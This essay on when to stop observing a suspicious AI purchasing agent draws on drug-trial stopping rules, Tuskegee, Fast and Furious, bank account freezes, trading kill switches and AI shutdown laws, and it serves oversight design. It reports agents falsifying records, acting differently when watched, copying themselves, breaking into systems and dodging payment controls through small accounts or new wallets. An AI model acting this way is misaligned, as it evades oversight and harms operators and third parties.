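In 2006 Pfizer was testing torcetrapib, a drug that raises "good" cholesterol, in a trial called ILLUMINATE. The 15,067 patients received either torcetrapib with atorvastatin, an established cholesterol drug, or atorvastatin alone (Barter, Caulfield and colleagues, 2007, *Effects of Torcetrapib in Patients at High Risk for Coronary Events*). Pfizer had invested nearly $1 billion in torcetrapib (Berenson, 2006, *End of Drug Trial Is a Big Loss for Pfizer*) and did not allow its own staff to see the results.

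The committee monitoring the torcetrapib trial reviewed deaths and other major events every month. Its threshold for acting was a p-value of 0.01 for the difference in deaths between patients taking the drug and those not taking it, as Pink Sheet's *Pfizer Terminates Torcetrapib Program* (2006) reports. In late October, the committee let the trial continue. On 1 December, it found 82 deaths among patients taking torcetrapib and 51 among the others.

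By a rough calculation, the trial would not have reached the limit if just one of the 82 deaths in the torcetrapib group had occurred in the other group. If torcetrapib made no difference, each of the 133 deaths would have been about equally likely to occur in either group, so the expected number in each would be 66.5, with a standard deviation of √133 / 2, or about 5.8. The 82 deaths are 2.7 standard deviations above the expected number, which gives a p-value of about 0.007. With 81 deaths against 52, the p-value would have been about 0.012.

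The committee also used its judgement. Berenson reports that it saw similar gaps in heart failure and other problems, and concluded that further results could not end up favouring the drug. But the limit on deaths already existed, so the committee did not have to argue that weekend about what it should be.

Pfizer acted within a day. Berenson reports that the committee called on Friday evening, although Pfizer's press release said the company learned of the recommendation on Saturday. Its chief scientist heard at 7 a.m. on Saturday, and executives decided to stop the trial before 11. Pfizer notified the FDA at 4 p.m., according to Patient Care Online, and told the public shortly after 9 p.m. Two days earlier, its chief executive had publicly promoted the drug, saying it might be one of the most important advances in heart disease for decades.

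The company therefore followed advice it was free to reject, even though it had a great deal to lose. Once independent experts had recommended stopping, it would have had trouble explaining a refusal to the FDA or to patients' families. It might have resisted more if the recommendation had been less clear-cut.

*Forecasting off-target drug toxicity using proteomic and genetic data* gives the trial's planned follow-up as about four and a half years. The trial was stopped after a median follow-up of 550 days, according to *Improving Assessment of Drug Safety Through Proteomics*. By then, there had been 31 more deaths in the torcetrapib group than in the control group. At the same rate, continuing to the planned end would have led to about 60 more excess deaths.

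The cause of the deaths was still unknown when the trial stopped, but researchers kept learning from it. Its organisers had taken blood samples from patients at the start and three months later, and the *Forecasting* paper uses samples from 494 of them to look for early signs of the drug's toxicity. Similarly, investigators can keep studying a suspended agent if someone has saved its records.

### Whether early stopping exaggerates effects

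A trial's results fluctuate while it is running, and a committee that checks them repeatedly is most likely to stop the trial when chance has pushed them to an extreme. *Stopping randomized trials early for benefit*, the plan for a large comparison of trials, calls this stopping at a "random high". Later trials of the same treatment would then tend to find a smaller effect.

The comparison, published in 2010, covered 63 medical questions and used relative risk, which is the risk with a treatment divided by the risk without it. On average, the relative risk in trials stopped early for benefit was 0.71 times that in similar trials that ran to completion. If the relative risk was 0.80 in the completed trials, a 20% reduction, it would typically be 0.57 in the trials stopped early, a 43% reduction. The exaggeration was greatest in small trials, and a formal stopping rule did not remove it.

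Berry, Carlin and Connor replied that early stopping does not substantively bias estimates of a treatment's effect. Two of the three worked for a company that designs trials of this kind, but a sound statistical argument supports them. Trials that reach a random high are stopped early, so the completed trials are also a selected sample and probably understate the effect.

The same selection can exaggerate harm. Barter and colleagues estimated that torcetrapib raised the risk of death by 58%, with a 95% confidence interval from 14% to 119%. The true increase may well be below 58%, but even 14% would be a good reason to stop giving patients the drug. Exaggeration matters more when people use stopped cases to estimate how dangerous AI agents are in general. People intervene when an agent looks most suspicious, so a record of interventions alone will overstate the danger.

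### The Tuskegee syphilis study

The US Public Health Service ran its study of untreated syphilis for 40 years without an independent monitoring committee or a fixed end date. In 1932 it began following about 600 Black men in Macon County, Alabama, roughly 400 of whom had the disease. Officials told them they were receiving treatment for "bad blood". The researchers had planned to observe the men for less than a year, but they kept extending the study and eventually intended to follow them until they died and could be autopsied.

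Penicillin became the standard treatment for syphilis in the 1940s, but the researchers withheld it. Under the stopping rule, the study should have ended at once when a cure became available, because continuing to watch did much more harm once doctors could prevent that harm, and knowledge about untreated syphilis became much less useful.

Peter Buxtun, who interviewed patients for the Public Health Service, objected to the study in 1966. By 1969 the agency now called the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was running it. That year the agency convened a review panel made up almost entirely of doctors, which chose to continue the study. The organisation that wanted the research had chosen the reviewers, and nobody on the panel represented the men.

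Buxtun eventually took the story to the Associated Press, which published it in July 1972. The government then appointed a new panel, which advised ending the study, and the assistant secretary for health ended it that November. Estimates of how many of the men died from syphilis or its complications range from 28 to 100.

Congress responded with the National Research Act of 1974. Federally funded research on people now generally needs approval from an institutional review board, a committee that weighs the risks to participants against the benefits and the knowledge the research may produce. The Belmont Report of 1979 set out the ethical principles behind the rules, including informed consent. For riskier studies, the board must renew its approval at least once a year, or the research has to stop. Researchers therefore have to justify continuing, rather than continuing until someone persuades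 them to stop, as happened in Tuskegee.

### Controlled delivery and Operation Fast and Furious

Police sometimes let a crime continue to find out who is behind it. In a controlled delivery, officers who discover a drug shipment let it travel on under surveillance, with a plan to end the observation and make arrests when someone collects it. The 1988 United Nations convention against drug trafficking also lets them remove or replace the drugs first, so that losing track of the shipment does less harm.

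Operation Fast and Furious had no such moment. The Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) opened the investigation in Phoenix, Arizona, in autumn 2009, after a gun shop reported suspicious purchases. Agents soon concluded that the customers were straw purchasers, people who buy guns on someone else's behalf, and that the guns were going to Mexican drug cartels. ATF and the local federal prosecutors decided to put off arrests and seizures, which officers call letting guns "walk", while they built a case against the leaders.

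*Statement of Michael E. Horowitz, Inspector General, U.S. Department of Justice* (Horowitz, 2012) summarised his office's review of the operation for Congress. The suspects bought over 2,000 guns for about $1.5 million, and agents seized only about 100 of them. One suspect, Jaime Avila, bought three rifles in January 2010, two months after ATF had identified him. Agents learned of the purchase three days later and made no attempt to find him or the rifles. That December, investigators recovered two of the three rifles at the scene where Brian Terry, a US border agent, had been shot dead. ATF arrested Avila the next day, the first arrest in an investigation that had lasted more than 13 months.

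ATF could not follow the guns across the border, so it was taking the risk without learning much of what was meant to justify it. In December 2009, another agency gave ATF information that might have led to an important figure in the network, but ATF had too few agents available before the holidays to follow it up. ATF later learned that the FBI and the Drug Enforcement Administration were already investigating the man. Asking other agencies what they knew might have been more useful than months of surveillance.

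Several people could have ended the operation. The Phoenix office and the prosecutors had enough evidence to make arrests or seize guns, but Horowitz found that no one responsible for the case in either office seriously questioned the delay. ATF's leaders in Washington could have closed the case over Phoenix's objections. The deputy director recognised it had to end and asked for an "exit strategy". He and the acting director did not review the strategy until after the case became public in January 2011, and nobody carried it out.

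Justice Department lawyers had another opportunity to question the operation when five senior officials reviewed 14 wiretap applications from it and from an earlier one that used similar tactics. The applications contained enough detail to prompt questions, but none of the five asked any. The three whom Horowitz's office interviewed said they didn't regularly read the applications and relied on summaries. Adding reviewers gives little protection if they all read the same summary.

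Horowitz found no evidence that Attorney General Eric Holder, the head of the Justice Department, knew about the operation before 31 January 2011. Senior officials knew by 17 December 2010 that the guns found where Terry died came from the operation, but they did not think this important enough to tell Holder. The House Oversight Committee's *Excused By Incompetence* (2012) quotes the review as naming Holder's deputy chief of staff, the acting deputy attorney general and the leaders of the Criminal Division among those who failed to alert him. A few ATF agents made the operation public. The department at first denied the allegations to the Senate, relying on assurances from the officials who had supervised the case, and withdrew its denial ten months later.

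The Justice Department began changing its rules before Horowitz finished his review. In March 2011, the deputy attorney general told prosecutors along the border that agents who knew guns were about to cross must stop them, even if this ended an investigation early. ATF also set up a programme for headquarters to monitor its most sensitive cases. Horowitz's six recommendations aimed to increase the department's oversight of ATF, and one would require officials to read enough of each wiretap application to form their own judgement. The March instruction removed the most discretion, because agents had to stop the guns however valuable the case was.

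### Conditions for watching an agent

These cases favour agreeing on the terms of observation before anyone becomes attached to what it might reveal. For the purchasing agent, the manufacturer could adopt the following conditions:

- Before observation begins, the payment company and the stablecoin issuer freeze the $34,000 they hold, much as police replace the drugs in a parcel.
- Observation ends immediately if the agent spends any of its $6,000 in cloud credit, opens another account or starts another server.
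- It ends after three days in any case, and the agent then stays suspended unless a named reviewer outside the purchasing department, with no stake in the agent, approves more time.
- The reviewer receives the original records as well as a summary, and sends written reasons for any extension to the chief executive.

The three-day limit is a guess. The manufacturer might reasonably choose a different limit, but it should choose before seeing the evidence. The freeze needs the cooperation of firms that may have their own reasons to wait, including requests from investigators to keep an account open.

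### Where AI agents differ

Monthly meetings were frequent enough for ILLUMINATE, which had roughly one additional death every 27 days. They would be far too slow for agents like those that broke into Hugging Face. A committee can set an agent's limits and review decisions afterwards, but software or staff on duty must enforce the limits. A milder form of this problem arises in short trials, where a committee may be impractical. The FDA suggests pausing before each dose increase to give the committee time to review, or appointing an independent monitor who can act faster. An operator could likewise pause an agent before each increase in its spending limit or access.

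Pfizer could end its trial by telling about 100 hospitals and clinics to stop giving patients the drug. But an agent that has copied itself may keep running after the operator shuts down the original, and money it has spent may be as hard to recover as the guns sold in Phoenix. The limits therefore need to apply to the first copy or payment, before the operator loses control of the consequences.

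Unlike a drug, an agent may also discover that it is being watched. It may find the investigation in emails or logs it can read, and a sudden freeze could alert it. It might then behave well until the observation period ends, or falsify records, as some of OpenAI's agents did. Three days of good behavior are therefore weak evidence of innocence if the agent could have known about the deadline. This is a reason to keep the investigation's records where the agent can't reach them, and to make suspension the default when time runs out.

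Statistical limits are also harder to set for one suspicious agent than for two groups of thousands of patients. According to the FDA, linking a drug to harms such as heart attacks, which occur in older patients anyway, requires comparing rates, while a single case of some rare reactions can implicate the drug. The manufacturer has one agent and no comparison group, so its limits have to be specific events, such as an unauthorised payment. A developer with thousands of copies of the same model in use could compare how often they open accounts, which would make its position more like a trial committee's.

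Finally, the purchasing agent's suppliers, unlike patients in a trial, have not agreed to take a risk. In that respect they are more like the people whom Fast and Furious endangered. Their lack of consent strengthens the case for keeping the observation period short and for warning them while it lasts.

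## The record of banks and markets in watching and freezing accounts

The first of the manufacturer's conditions for watching its purchasing agent is a freeze that only the payment company and the stablecoin issuer can impose. Financial institutions have long made decisions of this kind. Every day they find accounts that look suspicious and must choose whether to let the money move, hold it or close the account.

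### From an alert to a decision

Most cases start with monitoring software, which raises an alert when a payment doesn't fit the customer's usual pattern. An analyst reviews the alert and either dismisses it or passes it to an investigator. If the investigator also finds the activity suspicious, the institution files a suspicious activity report with the government. The institution decides separately whether to keep the account open, restrict it or close it.

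In the United States, banks must report suspicious transactions of $5,000 or more to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the Treasury, and many payment companies must report from $2,000. In joint guidance with the banking regulators, FinCEN (2025) restated the deadline as 30 days after the institution first detects the suspicious facts, or 60 days if it can't identify a suspect at first. In urgent cases, such as ongoing money laundering, a bank must also telephone the authorities immediately. UK institutions have no fixed deadline but must report as soon as practicable.

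In the US, filing a suspicious activity report (SAR) does not itself halt a customer's transactions. Mondaq's *Agencies Issue FAQs on SAR Filings for Covered Financial Institutions* explains that an institution does not have to drop a customer it has reported or escalate after a set number of reports.

The institution doesn't have to separately review the customer later, either. FinCEN suggested in 2000 that institutions report continuing suspicious activity at least every 90 days, and people came to mistake this for a duty to review every reported customer again. Under the 2025 guidance, institutions may rely on their ordinary monitoring instead, and one that chooses to follow FinCEN's schedule would file its first report on day 30 and its second on day 150. An institution that decides not to file doesn't have to record why.

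These rules leave staff more time for the cases that matter most to the police. But they let a reported account stay open with no deadline for anyone to justify keeping it open. The manufacturer's three-day limit on watching its agent is much stricter.

### The ban on tipping off

An institution must keep its report secret from the customer, who might otherwise move the money or destroy evidence. In the US, staff who deliberately reveal a report face up to five years in prison. The UK offence of "tipping off", which covers disclosures likely to harm an investigation, carries up to two years. Data-breach laws, by contrast, often require companies to tell the people affected.

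Keeping the report secret works well when the customer is the suspect, but an AI agent may have opened the account in its operator's name. The payment company's customer on paper would then be the manufacturer, the party that most needs a warning. US law would let the company discuss the payments with the manufacturer, because the secrecy covers the report and not the underlying facts. But the company would probably do so by emailing the address on the account, and the agent may be reading that inbox.

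### When police ask a bank to keep an account open

Investigators sometimes want a suspicious account to stay open. A typical reason, according to the Civic Research Institute's *When Law Enforcement Requests That a Suspicious Account Remain Open* (2007), is that a customer who loses the account is likely to take the money offshore, to an institution that investigators can't monitor.

FinCEN's *Requests by Law Enforcement for Financial Institutions to Maintain Accounts* (2007) advises institutions that are asked to keep an account open to get the request in writing from a supervisor or a government lawyer. The request should state its purpose and last no more than six months, although the law enforcement agency can make another when it expires. The institution makes the final decision on whether to keep the account open, and must go on filing suspicious activity reports while it does. The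 NCUA (2021), which regulates US credit unions, and other agencies added that nobody should criticise an institution solely for agreeing to a request or for closing the account.

Congress has since turned part of this advice into law. Under the U.S. Code's *Safe Harbor with Respect to Keep Open Directives*, an institution that keeps an account open at an agency's valid request is not liable for doing so under the anti-money-laundering rules, and regulators may not penalise it solely for that. The request must include an end date, and the agency must send FinCEN a copy within two business days.

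Fast and Furious would have benefited from an end date and a written purpose. But the investigators who want the evidence also write the request, and neither the guidance nor the law requires anyone to weigh the harm to people the account holder may be cheating. A similar request to keep a suspicious AI agent running would need a reviewer to weigh the harm to the people it may be affecting.

### The UK's consent system

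A UK bank that suspects a payment involves the proceeds of crime may commit an offence by making it. To protect itself, the bank can first ask the National Crime Agency for consent, in a request known as a defence against money laundering. The bank holds the payment while the agency decides.

The NCA has seven working days to answer. If it doesn't reply, the bank may go ahead. Neopay's *UKFIU Annual Report shows Denied DAML Requests up 59%* explains that if the NCA refuses, the bank can't make the payment. According to the law firm Clifford Chance (2025), investigators then have 31 days to obtain a court order over the money, and a court can extend this by up to 31 days at a time, for up to 186 further days. If the time runs out without an order, the bank may make the payment.

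The final decision passes from the bank to the state for a limited period. The state has to keep acting to hold the money, which protects innocent customers from an indefinite freeze. FinCEN makes no such decision for US institutions, which have to decide for themselves whether to release a payment.

The National Crime Agency's *SARs Annual Report 2024* (2025) counts 57,081 consent requests in the year to March 2024. The agency took 3.11 days on average to decide and refused 2,881 requests, or about 5%. It later granted 906 of the refused requests, almost a third, mainly because investigators had used the extra time to look further. Some of these delays were probably wrongful, though a later grant doesn't prove that the customer was innocent. Each delay kept a customer from using money for days or weeks.

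The following year, the average fell to 2.8 days, and authorities denied suspected criminals a record £382.6 million, according to CILEx Regulation's *UKFIU SARs Annual Report 2025* (2026). The record depended heavily on a single case that accounted for more than £103 million, according to The Paypers' *UK authorities freeze GBP 383 mln in suspected criminal funds*.

Even closing an account can require consent, because the bank has to pay out the balance. In a case from AMLP Forum's *UKFIU publishes March 2025 SARs Reporter Booklet*, a financial institution wanted to drop a business customer with £10 million in annual transactions, including a £50,000 transfer linked to fraud. The NCA's financial intelligence unit refused consent and passed the case to the police, who uncovered a larger fraud network, so investigators can sometimes learn more even when a suspect's money is held.

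The system has a gap for small sums. Since January 2023, banks and payment firms have been able to keep operating an account without consent if the suspected criminal money is below £1,000. An agent could stay under that limit by spreading its funds across many small accounts.

### How much the reports catch

FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) gives a total of 4.8 million suspicious activity reports, up from 4.3 million three years earlier. The UK received 866,616 in the year to March 2025. The banking sector filed about 84% of these and cryptocurrency exchanges under 2%, according to the National Crime Agency's *SARs Annual Report Annexes*.

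Suspicious activity reports help investigators more often than they start investigations. In 2025, 88.6% of the cases that US tax investigators opened had such a report or another required financial filing about the main subject, but only 11.7% began with one. The UK government's *Economic Crime Plan 2 outcomes progress report* found that suspicious activity reports contributed to 36% of the value of assets denied to criminals in the year ending 2023. It is harder to measure how much criminal money escapes, but *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents*, by the economist Tyler Cowen and Sonia Farrell Pearson, cites a 2011 United Nations report that put the share of laundered proceeds seized at under 1%.

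Speed matters even when the victim reports the fraud. FinCEN runs a rapid response programme to trace money stolen through online fraud. In fiscal year 2025, victims and their banks reported $362.6 million in losses to the programme, and its partners froze $182.2 million. The rest had presumably been transferred elsewhere or was held by institutions that couldn't or wouldn't freeze it.

Some of the worst failures came from banks that limited spending on monitoring. TD Bank pleaded guilty to US charges in October 2024. The Justice Department found that the bank had left 92% of its transaction volume, about $18.3 trillion, outside its automated monitoring for more than six years while holding down its compliance budget. The bank's fine from FinCEN made up most of the $1.3 billion in penalties the agency imposed that fiscal year.

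In 2021 the UK bank NatWest pleaded guilty in a case brought by the Financial Conduct Authority over a gold dealer that had deposited about £365 million in five years, roughly £264 million of it in cash. The regulator found that employees handling the cash had reported their suspicions to the bank's own investigators, who took no appropriate action.

### Knight Capital and the trading kill switch

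Bank investigations take days or weeks, but trading software can ruin a firm in less than an hour. On the morning of 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a US brokerage, began using new trading software that its staff had installed on only seven of eight servers. Old code on the eighth server sent unintended orders. In about 45 minutes, Knight made over 4 million trades and lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million a minute.

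The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) published its findings on Knight in 2013. Before the market opened, Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails mentioning an error, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. While looking for the fault, staff removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which increased the losses. The account that built up the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the account to any automatic control on the firm's overall exposure.

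Knight's staff didn't understand what was happening, and they had no rehearsed procedure for stopping before they understood it. Conflicts of interest can't explain the delay, because Knight bore the loss itself and so had a strong reason to stop quickly. It also needed nobody's permission to stop.

The SEC had adopted the market access rule against such failures in 2010, and Knight was the first firm it penalised under the rule. A broker with direct access to an exchange must check orders automatically before sending them, and block any that exceed preset credit or capital limits. The broker must generally have direct and exclusive control of these checks, so a customer whose trading program uses the broker's connection can't loosen them. The SEC requires the checks, the broker chooses the limits, and software enforces them without anyone first having to establish why an order exceeded them.

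A trading kill switch works on the same principle. It cancels a firm's outstanding orders at once but can't undo completed trades. A payment company could similarly block further payments by an agent but would struggle to recover those already made.

The rules also differ in what happens when nobody makes a decision:

| Rule | Time allowed | If nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| US suspicious activity report | 30 days, or 60 without a suspect | The institution breaks the law, but the account stays open |
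| US request to keep an account open | Up to six months, renewable | The request lapses and the institution decides |
| UK consent request | Seven working days | The bank may make the payment |
| UK refusal of consent | 31 days, plus up to 186 with a court's approval | The bank may make the payment |
| US market access rule | None | Software blocks orders over the limit |

### The case for payment firms

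If an agent needs money to do much harm, the firms that move money could stop it without access to its model or servers. *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?* makes this case. Denton published it in 2025 on a blog where Bank of England staff write in a personal capacity. He argues that payments are easy to count and pass through a fairly small number of firms that can see and refuse them. Banks and card networks already monitor and block payments to enforce sanctions and money-laundering rules. Cutting off an agent's access to payments could therefore serve as a "kill switch" that is easy to reverse if the fears prove mistaken.

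Denton lists several possible rules, including a register of the wallets that agents control, caps on their spending, and pre-arranged powers to cut agents off in high-risk situations. He leaves open who would hold those powers, but suggests that a central bank might handle threats to financial stability while consumer regulators keep the register, or that a new authority might do all of this. In his scheme, payment firms would carry out an intervention, but someone else might order it.

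Cowen and Pearson, writing in August 2026, consider a harder case, an "untethered" agent whose actions nobody can usefully trace to a responsible person or company. Its creator may have died, or its owner may be an empty shell company. The law can't compel such an agent, but it can compel the businesses the agent needs, such as cloud providers and payment companies. These businesses could refuse to serve an unregistered agent, or become liable for its conduct if they served it. A registered agent would have to hold money that a court could seize.

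They present this as a thought experiment, not a recommendation, and concede that an agent could evade it with stolen credentials, privately owned hardware or a person paid to act as a front. They think the rules would mostly catch agents already inclined to obey. They also warn that repeated use of an imperfect kill switch could favour agents that are good at escaping it, as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. This warning is speculative, but it is another reason to test a kill switch before relying on it.

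The proposal is most convincing where no operator exists to take responsibility. The purchasing agent does have an operator, the manufacturer, which can shut down the program tonight. A payment company is most useful when the operator can't be found, won't act or doesn't know about the account.

### Payments without purposes

The strongest reason not to leave the whole decision to payment firms is that they can see so little. A payment company that holds the purchasing agent's $25,000 sees real suppliers sending refunds to what looks like a business account. Those payments would look the same whether the agent was innocent, self-serving or hijacked. Financial institutions registered with FinCEN can share information about suspected money laundering with one another, but that channel doesn't include AI developers or operators, who hold the logs that could show which kind of agent it is.

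Some harm also involves no payment. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did so without buying anything, which counts against Denton's claim that AI systems without financial access cannot act at a meaningful scale.

A payment firm's interests can distort its decision in either direction. Suppose a suspicious account earns the firm $10 a day in fees, the evidence is worth nothing to the firm, and it expects to lose $2,000 a day in penalties and compensation if the account is harmful. Under the stopping rule, the firm closes the account once p reaches 10 / 2,000 = 0.005, when 199 out of 200 such accounts are harmless. If legal protection for following a police request cut the expected loss to $5 a day, the threshold would rise to 10 / 5 = 2. A probability can't exceed 1, so the firm would never have a reason of its own to close the account. These invented figures show how a firm with the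 same evidence might drop harmless customers in one case and keep a dangerous one in another.

Governments have also used banks' self-protection for their own ends. In 2013, the US Justice Department began Operation Choke Point, which pressed banks to drop payday lenders, gun dealers and other lawful businesses. The department ended it in 2017 after acknowledging the damage to legitimate companies. The economist James Broughel writes that a banking regulator later sent letters urging banks to hold off on serving cryptocurrency clients.

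Broughel nevertheless defends enforcement through intermediaries. He thinks those campaigns went wrong by choosing unpopular but legal targets and by relying on private pressure from bank supervisors. In his view, a defensible rule would openly use the law to target conduct that nobody defends. Theft by an agent meets that standard, but merely being flagged as suspicious does not, so his test supports a short hold during an investigation more readily than a ban on any agent that looks suspicious.

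Private cryptocurrency wallets limit all of these powers because a program can use one without going through a bank's checks, as *Agent-to-Agent Finance* points out. Denton replies that agents will still need to exchange cryptocurrency for ordinary money, and that the exchanges can act as checkpoints. This is true of most spending today, but an agent that earns cryptocurrency and rents servers from firms that accept it, as Qu and colleagues describe, never has to use an exchange. Broughel answers that money-laundering rules also miss many offenders, and that people should judge a rule by how much it improves behaviour overall. That is a fair defence of having the rule, but a poor reason to rely on it alone.

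### What can block an agent's payments in late 2026

UK firms can decline transfers and freeze accounts. Since October 2024, they have also been able to hold an outgoing payment for up to four business days while they investigate, if they have reasonable grounds to suspect that someone other than the payer is committing fraud. This could help if an outsider had hijacked the purchasing agent. It fits less well if the agent is acting on its own, because the law doesn't treat software as a person who can commit fraud.

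Card payments offer finer control. In 2025, Visa and Mastercard introduced services that give an AI agent its own payment token, which replaces the card number and can have spending limits. The bank that issued the card can decline a payment or disable the token without cancelling the customer's card. These controls work only if the agent uses the token. If it pays with an ordinary card number it found in an email, the bank may not be able to tell that an AI system is involved.

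The largest stablecoin issuers, Tether and Circle, can block a wallet address so that their tokens can't leave it. They mostly do this for the police, courts or sanctions authorities, so an operator that contacts them directly may have to wait for one of these authorities to act. The GENIUS Act, a 2025 US law that takes effect by January 2027, will require issuers to be able to freeze tokens when they receive a lawful order. An issuer has to know which address to block, and an agent can create a new address in seconds and move its tokens there before the block.

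### The purchasing agent's three accounts

When the accountant calls about the $25,000, the payment company can probably suspend the account that day under its own terms of service. First it has to find out who speaks for the account holder. The agent opened the account and may have supplied the contact details, so if the company emails to ask whether everything is in order, the agent itself could reply that it is. The company should instead call the manufacturer on a number from public records.

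It should then freeze the account rather than close it. Closing it would protect the payment company but would pay out the $25,000, possibly to a wallet the agent had named. A freeze keeps the money and the record in place. If the agent was innocent, a freeze of a few days would cost some early-payment discounts, and a freeze of a month might leave suppliers short of cash.

The $9,000 in stablecoin is more urgent because the agent could exchange it for bitcoin within minutes, and waiting for the issuer to receive a police request may take too long. If the agent keeps the wallet's key on a server the manufacturer runs, the manufacturer's staff may be able to copy the key and move the tokens to a safe address before the issuer replies. They should save the server's records before doing anything else.

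The $6,000 in cloud credit falls outside the banking rules. A cloud provider has no general duty to file suspicious activity reports, and no consent system requires it to wait before starting another server. The manufacturer has to contact the provider directly and ask it to lock the account.

Even if all three firms cooperated, only the manufacturer could immediately block fraudulent orders placed on its credit. The payment company can help most by imposing a hold within minutes and letting it expire after a few days, unless someone who has read the agent's logs gives a reason to extend it.

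## Laws and bills: who may order intervention

The manufacturer can switch off its program, and the payment company can hold the $25,000 under its terms of service. If both prefer to wait, someone with legal authority would have to order them to act, but hardly anyone has that authority for AI systems. Perez surveyed forty laws, technical standards and company policies on AI and found that only seven contain a binding requirement to stop anything, and only three of those apply to an AI system while it is running.

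### The few powers already in law

Those three are the EU's AI Act and laws in South Korea and Vietnam. In South Korea, the head of any central government agency can require a developer, provider or user to shut down an AI service to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. The recipient can refuse only with good cause. Perez doubts this would work in an emergency, because so many agencies hold the power and no dedicated institution supports it. The power also wouldn't cover an agent that only takes money.

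Under Vietnam's law, which took effect in March 2026, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall a system after a serious incident. Government agencies can also require a temporary suspension without waiting to see whether the company acts. Perez considers this the most complete division of responsibility in any national law he examined.

The other four laws mostly provide for stopping a service or one customer's use of it. Under China's 2023 rules for generative AI, regulators can suspend a service if its provider refuses to correct a problem or the circumstances are serious. California gives AI companies 96 hours to revoke the licence of a customer who has removed a system's ability to label its output as AI-made, but the system keeps running for everyone else.

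Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have each published a framework describing when they would delay or withhold a dangerous model, but none covers halting a model that is already running.

### The EU's AI Act

Article 26(5) of the AI Act requires the operator to act first. If the operator has reason to consider that a high-risk system presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must suspend use and inform the provider and the national authority. "Reason to consider" is a low standard of proof, which suits a step the operator can easily reverse. But the operator itself decides whether the standard is met, and it monitors the system against instructions the provider wrote. A manufacturer whose interests put its stopping point at 0.67 could honestly believe that it doesn't yet have a reason.

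Article 20 requires the provider to correct a high-risk system that breaks the Act, if necessary by disabling, withdrawing or recalling it. Perez points out that this duty can fall to a company that cannot carry it out. A firm that puts its own name on somebody else's high-risk system, or substantially modifies it, generally becomes the provider. The company that built the system, and may still be running the model, then owes the new provider information and reasonable technical access, but these are meant to help certify the system, not stop it.

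If a national authority finds under Article 79 that a risky system breaks the Act, it must order the responsible company to fix, withdraw or recall it within a set period of at most fifteen working days. If the company doesn't comply, the authority must itself restrict or withdraw the system. At the illustrative figures for the purchasing agent, with p at 0.2, fifteen working days (three weeks) of unrestricted running would cost $210,000 in expected harm.

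Much of this is not yet in effect. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law that came into force in July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). These include the operator's duty to suspend, the provider's duty to correct and the Article 14 requirement that high-risk systems have a stop button or something similar. The authorities' powers have applied since August 2026, but they have few breaches to act on until the deferred duties apply.

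Even after December 2027, the manufacturer would probably have no duty to suspend its purchasing agent. The Act classifies systems as high-risk by their use, such as hiring, credit scoring or running critical infrastructure, and buying factory supplies isn't on the list.

The European Commission has a separate power over general-purpose models, which most agents run on. Since August 2026, Article 93 of the AI Act has allowed it to require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This power is poorly suited to stopping a single agent, because withdrawing the model would cut off every other customer.

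A voluntary code of practice for these models comes closer to addressing the problem of outside assets. It requires developers who sign to assess the risk of loss of control, and lists "power-seeking behaviour" among the possible causes. They also agree to restrict or withdraw a model if they can't find its risks acceptable, but they make that judgement themselves.

### The June 2026 directive to Anthropic

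The US government has already taken leading AI models off the market without a law written for the purpose. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It gave the related Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, to a small group of cybersecurity defenders and infrastructure companies. Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including those it employed. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone. The company had 90 minutes to take Fable down, according to the headline of an Axios report that Perez cites.

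The government never published the directive or stated its legal basis. It cited a demonstrated way around the models' safeguards but disclosed no specific finding about national security. Anthropic objected that the method was narrow and already known, that other public models had comparable abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but wanted a statutory process that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

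Access returned in stages after Anthropic trained a classifier, a program that screens requests, to block the demonstrated method. Fable 5 was available worldwide again on 1 July, 19 days after the directive. Perez notes that the restart depended on evidence that the fault was fixed, a condition that existing laws on stopping AI almost entirely omit.

The episode is strong evidence that a determined government can act within hours, but weaker evidence that the government acted well. The order was directed at foreigners, yet it cut off a service that, according to Perez, hundreds of millions of people used. Without the government's reasons, outsiders can't tell whether this was a wrongful stop. The directive also concerned what people might do with the models, and nobody alleged that an agent was acting on its own. Export controls govern who may have access to a technology, so they would be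 an awkward way to stop an American manufacturer's agent in an American factory.

The directive has no support in the executive order signed a week earlier. The order recognises the risks of advanced AI and agents, but it doesn't say who may halt them and declines to authorise compulsory licensing. That month, OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-5.6 under protest at the government's request. The request was backed only by voluntary agreements.

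### The AI Kill Switch Act

Six weeks after the directive, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a bill to create the kind of statutory process missing in June. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026) would let the Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, order a company to limit or shut down its AI after a "covered incident". The secretary would first have to consult the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence.

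The bill covers companies that offer an AI system to others and earn at least $500 million a year from it, if developing the system took more than $100 million of computing power at market prices. There are four kinds of covered incident:

- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something its developer or operator didn't intend, causing at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage.
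- It hides an ability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

The thresholds of 10 deaths and $100 million therefore apply to only one of the four. An agent that pursues an unintended goal would qualify even if it hurt no one, so the secretary's discretion would be very broad. The main limit is that the order must be proportionate to the nature and immediacy of the incident. Anadolu Agency says officials could start by having a company limit access, reduce computing power or disable one ability. The company, rather than the government, would carry out the order. It would also have to save the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and its operating records, tell affected users where practicable and confirm that it had complied.

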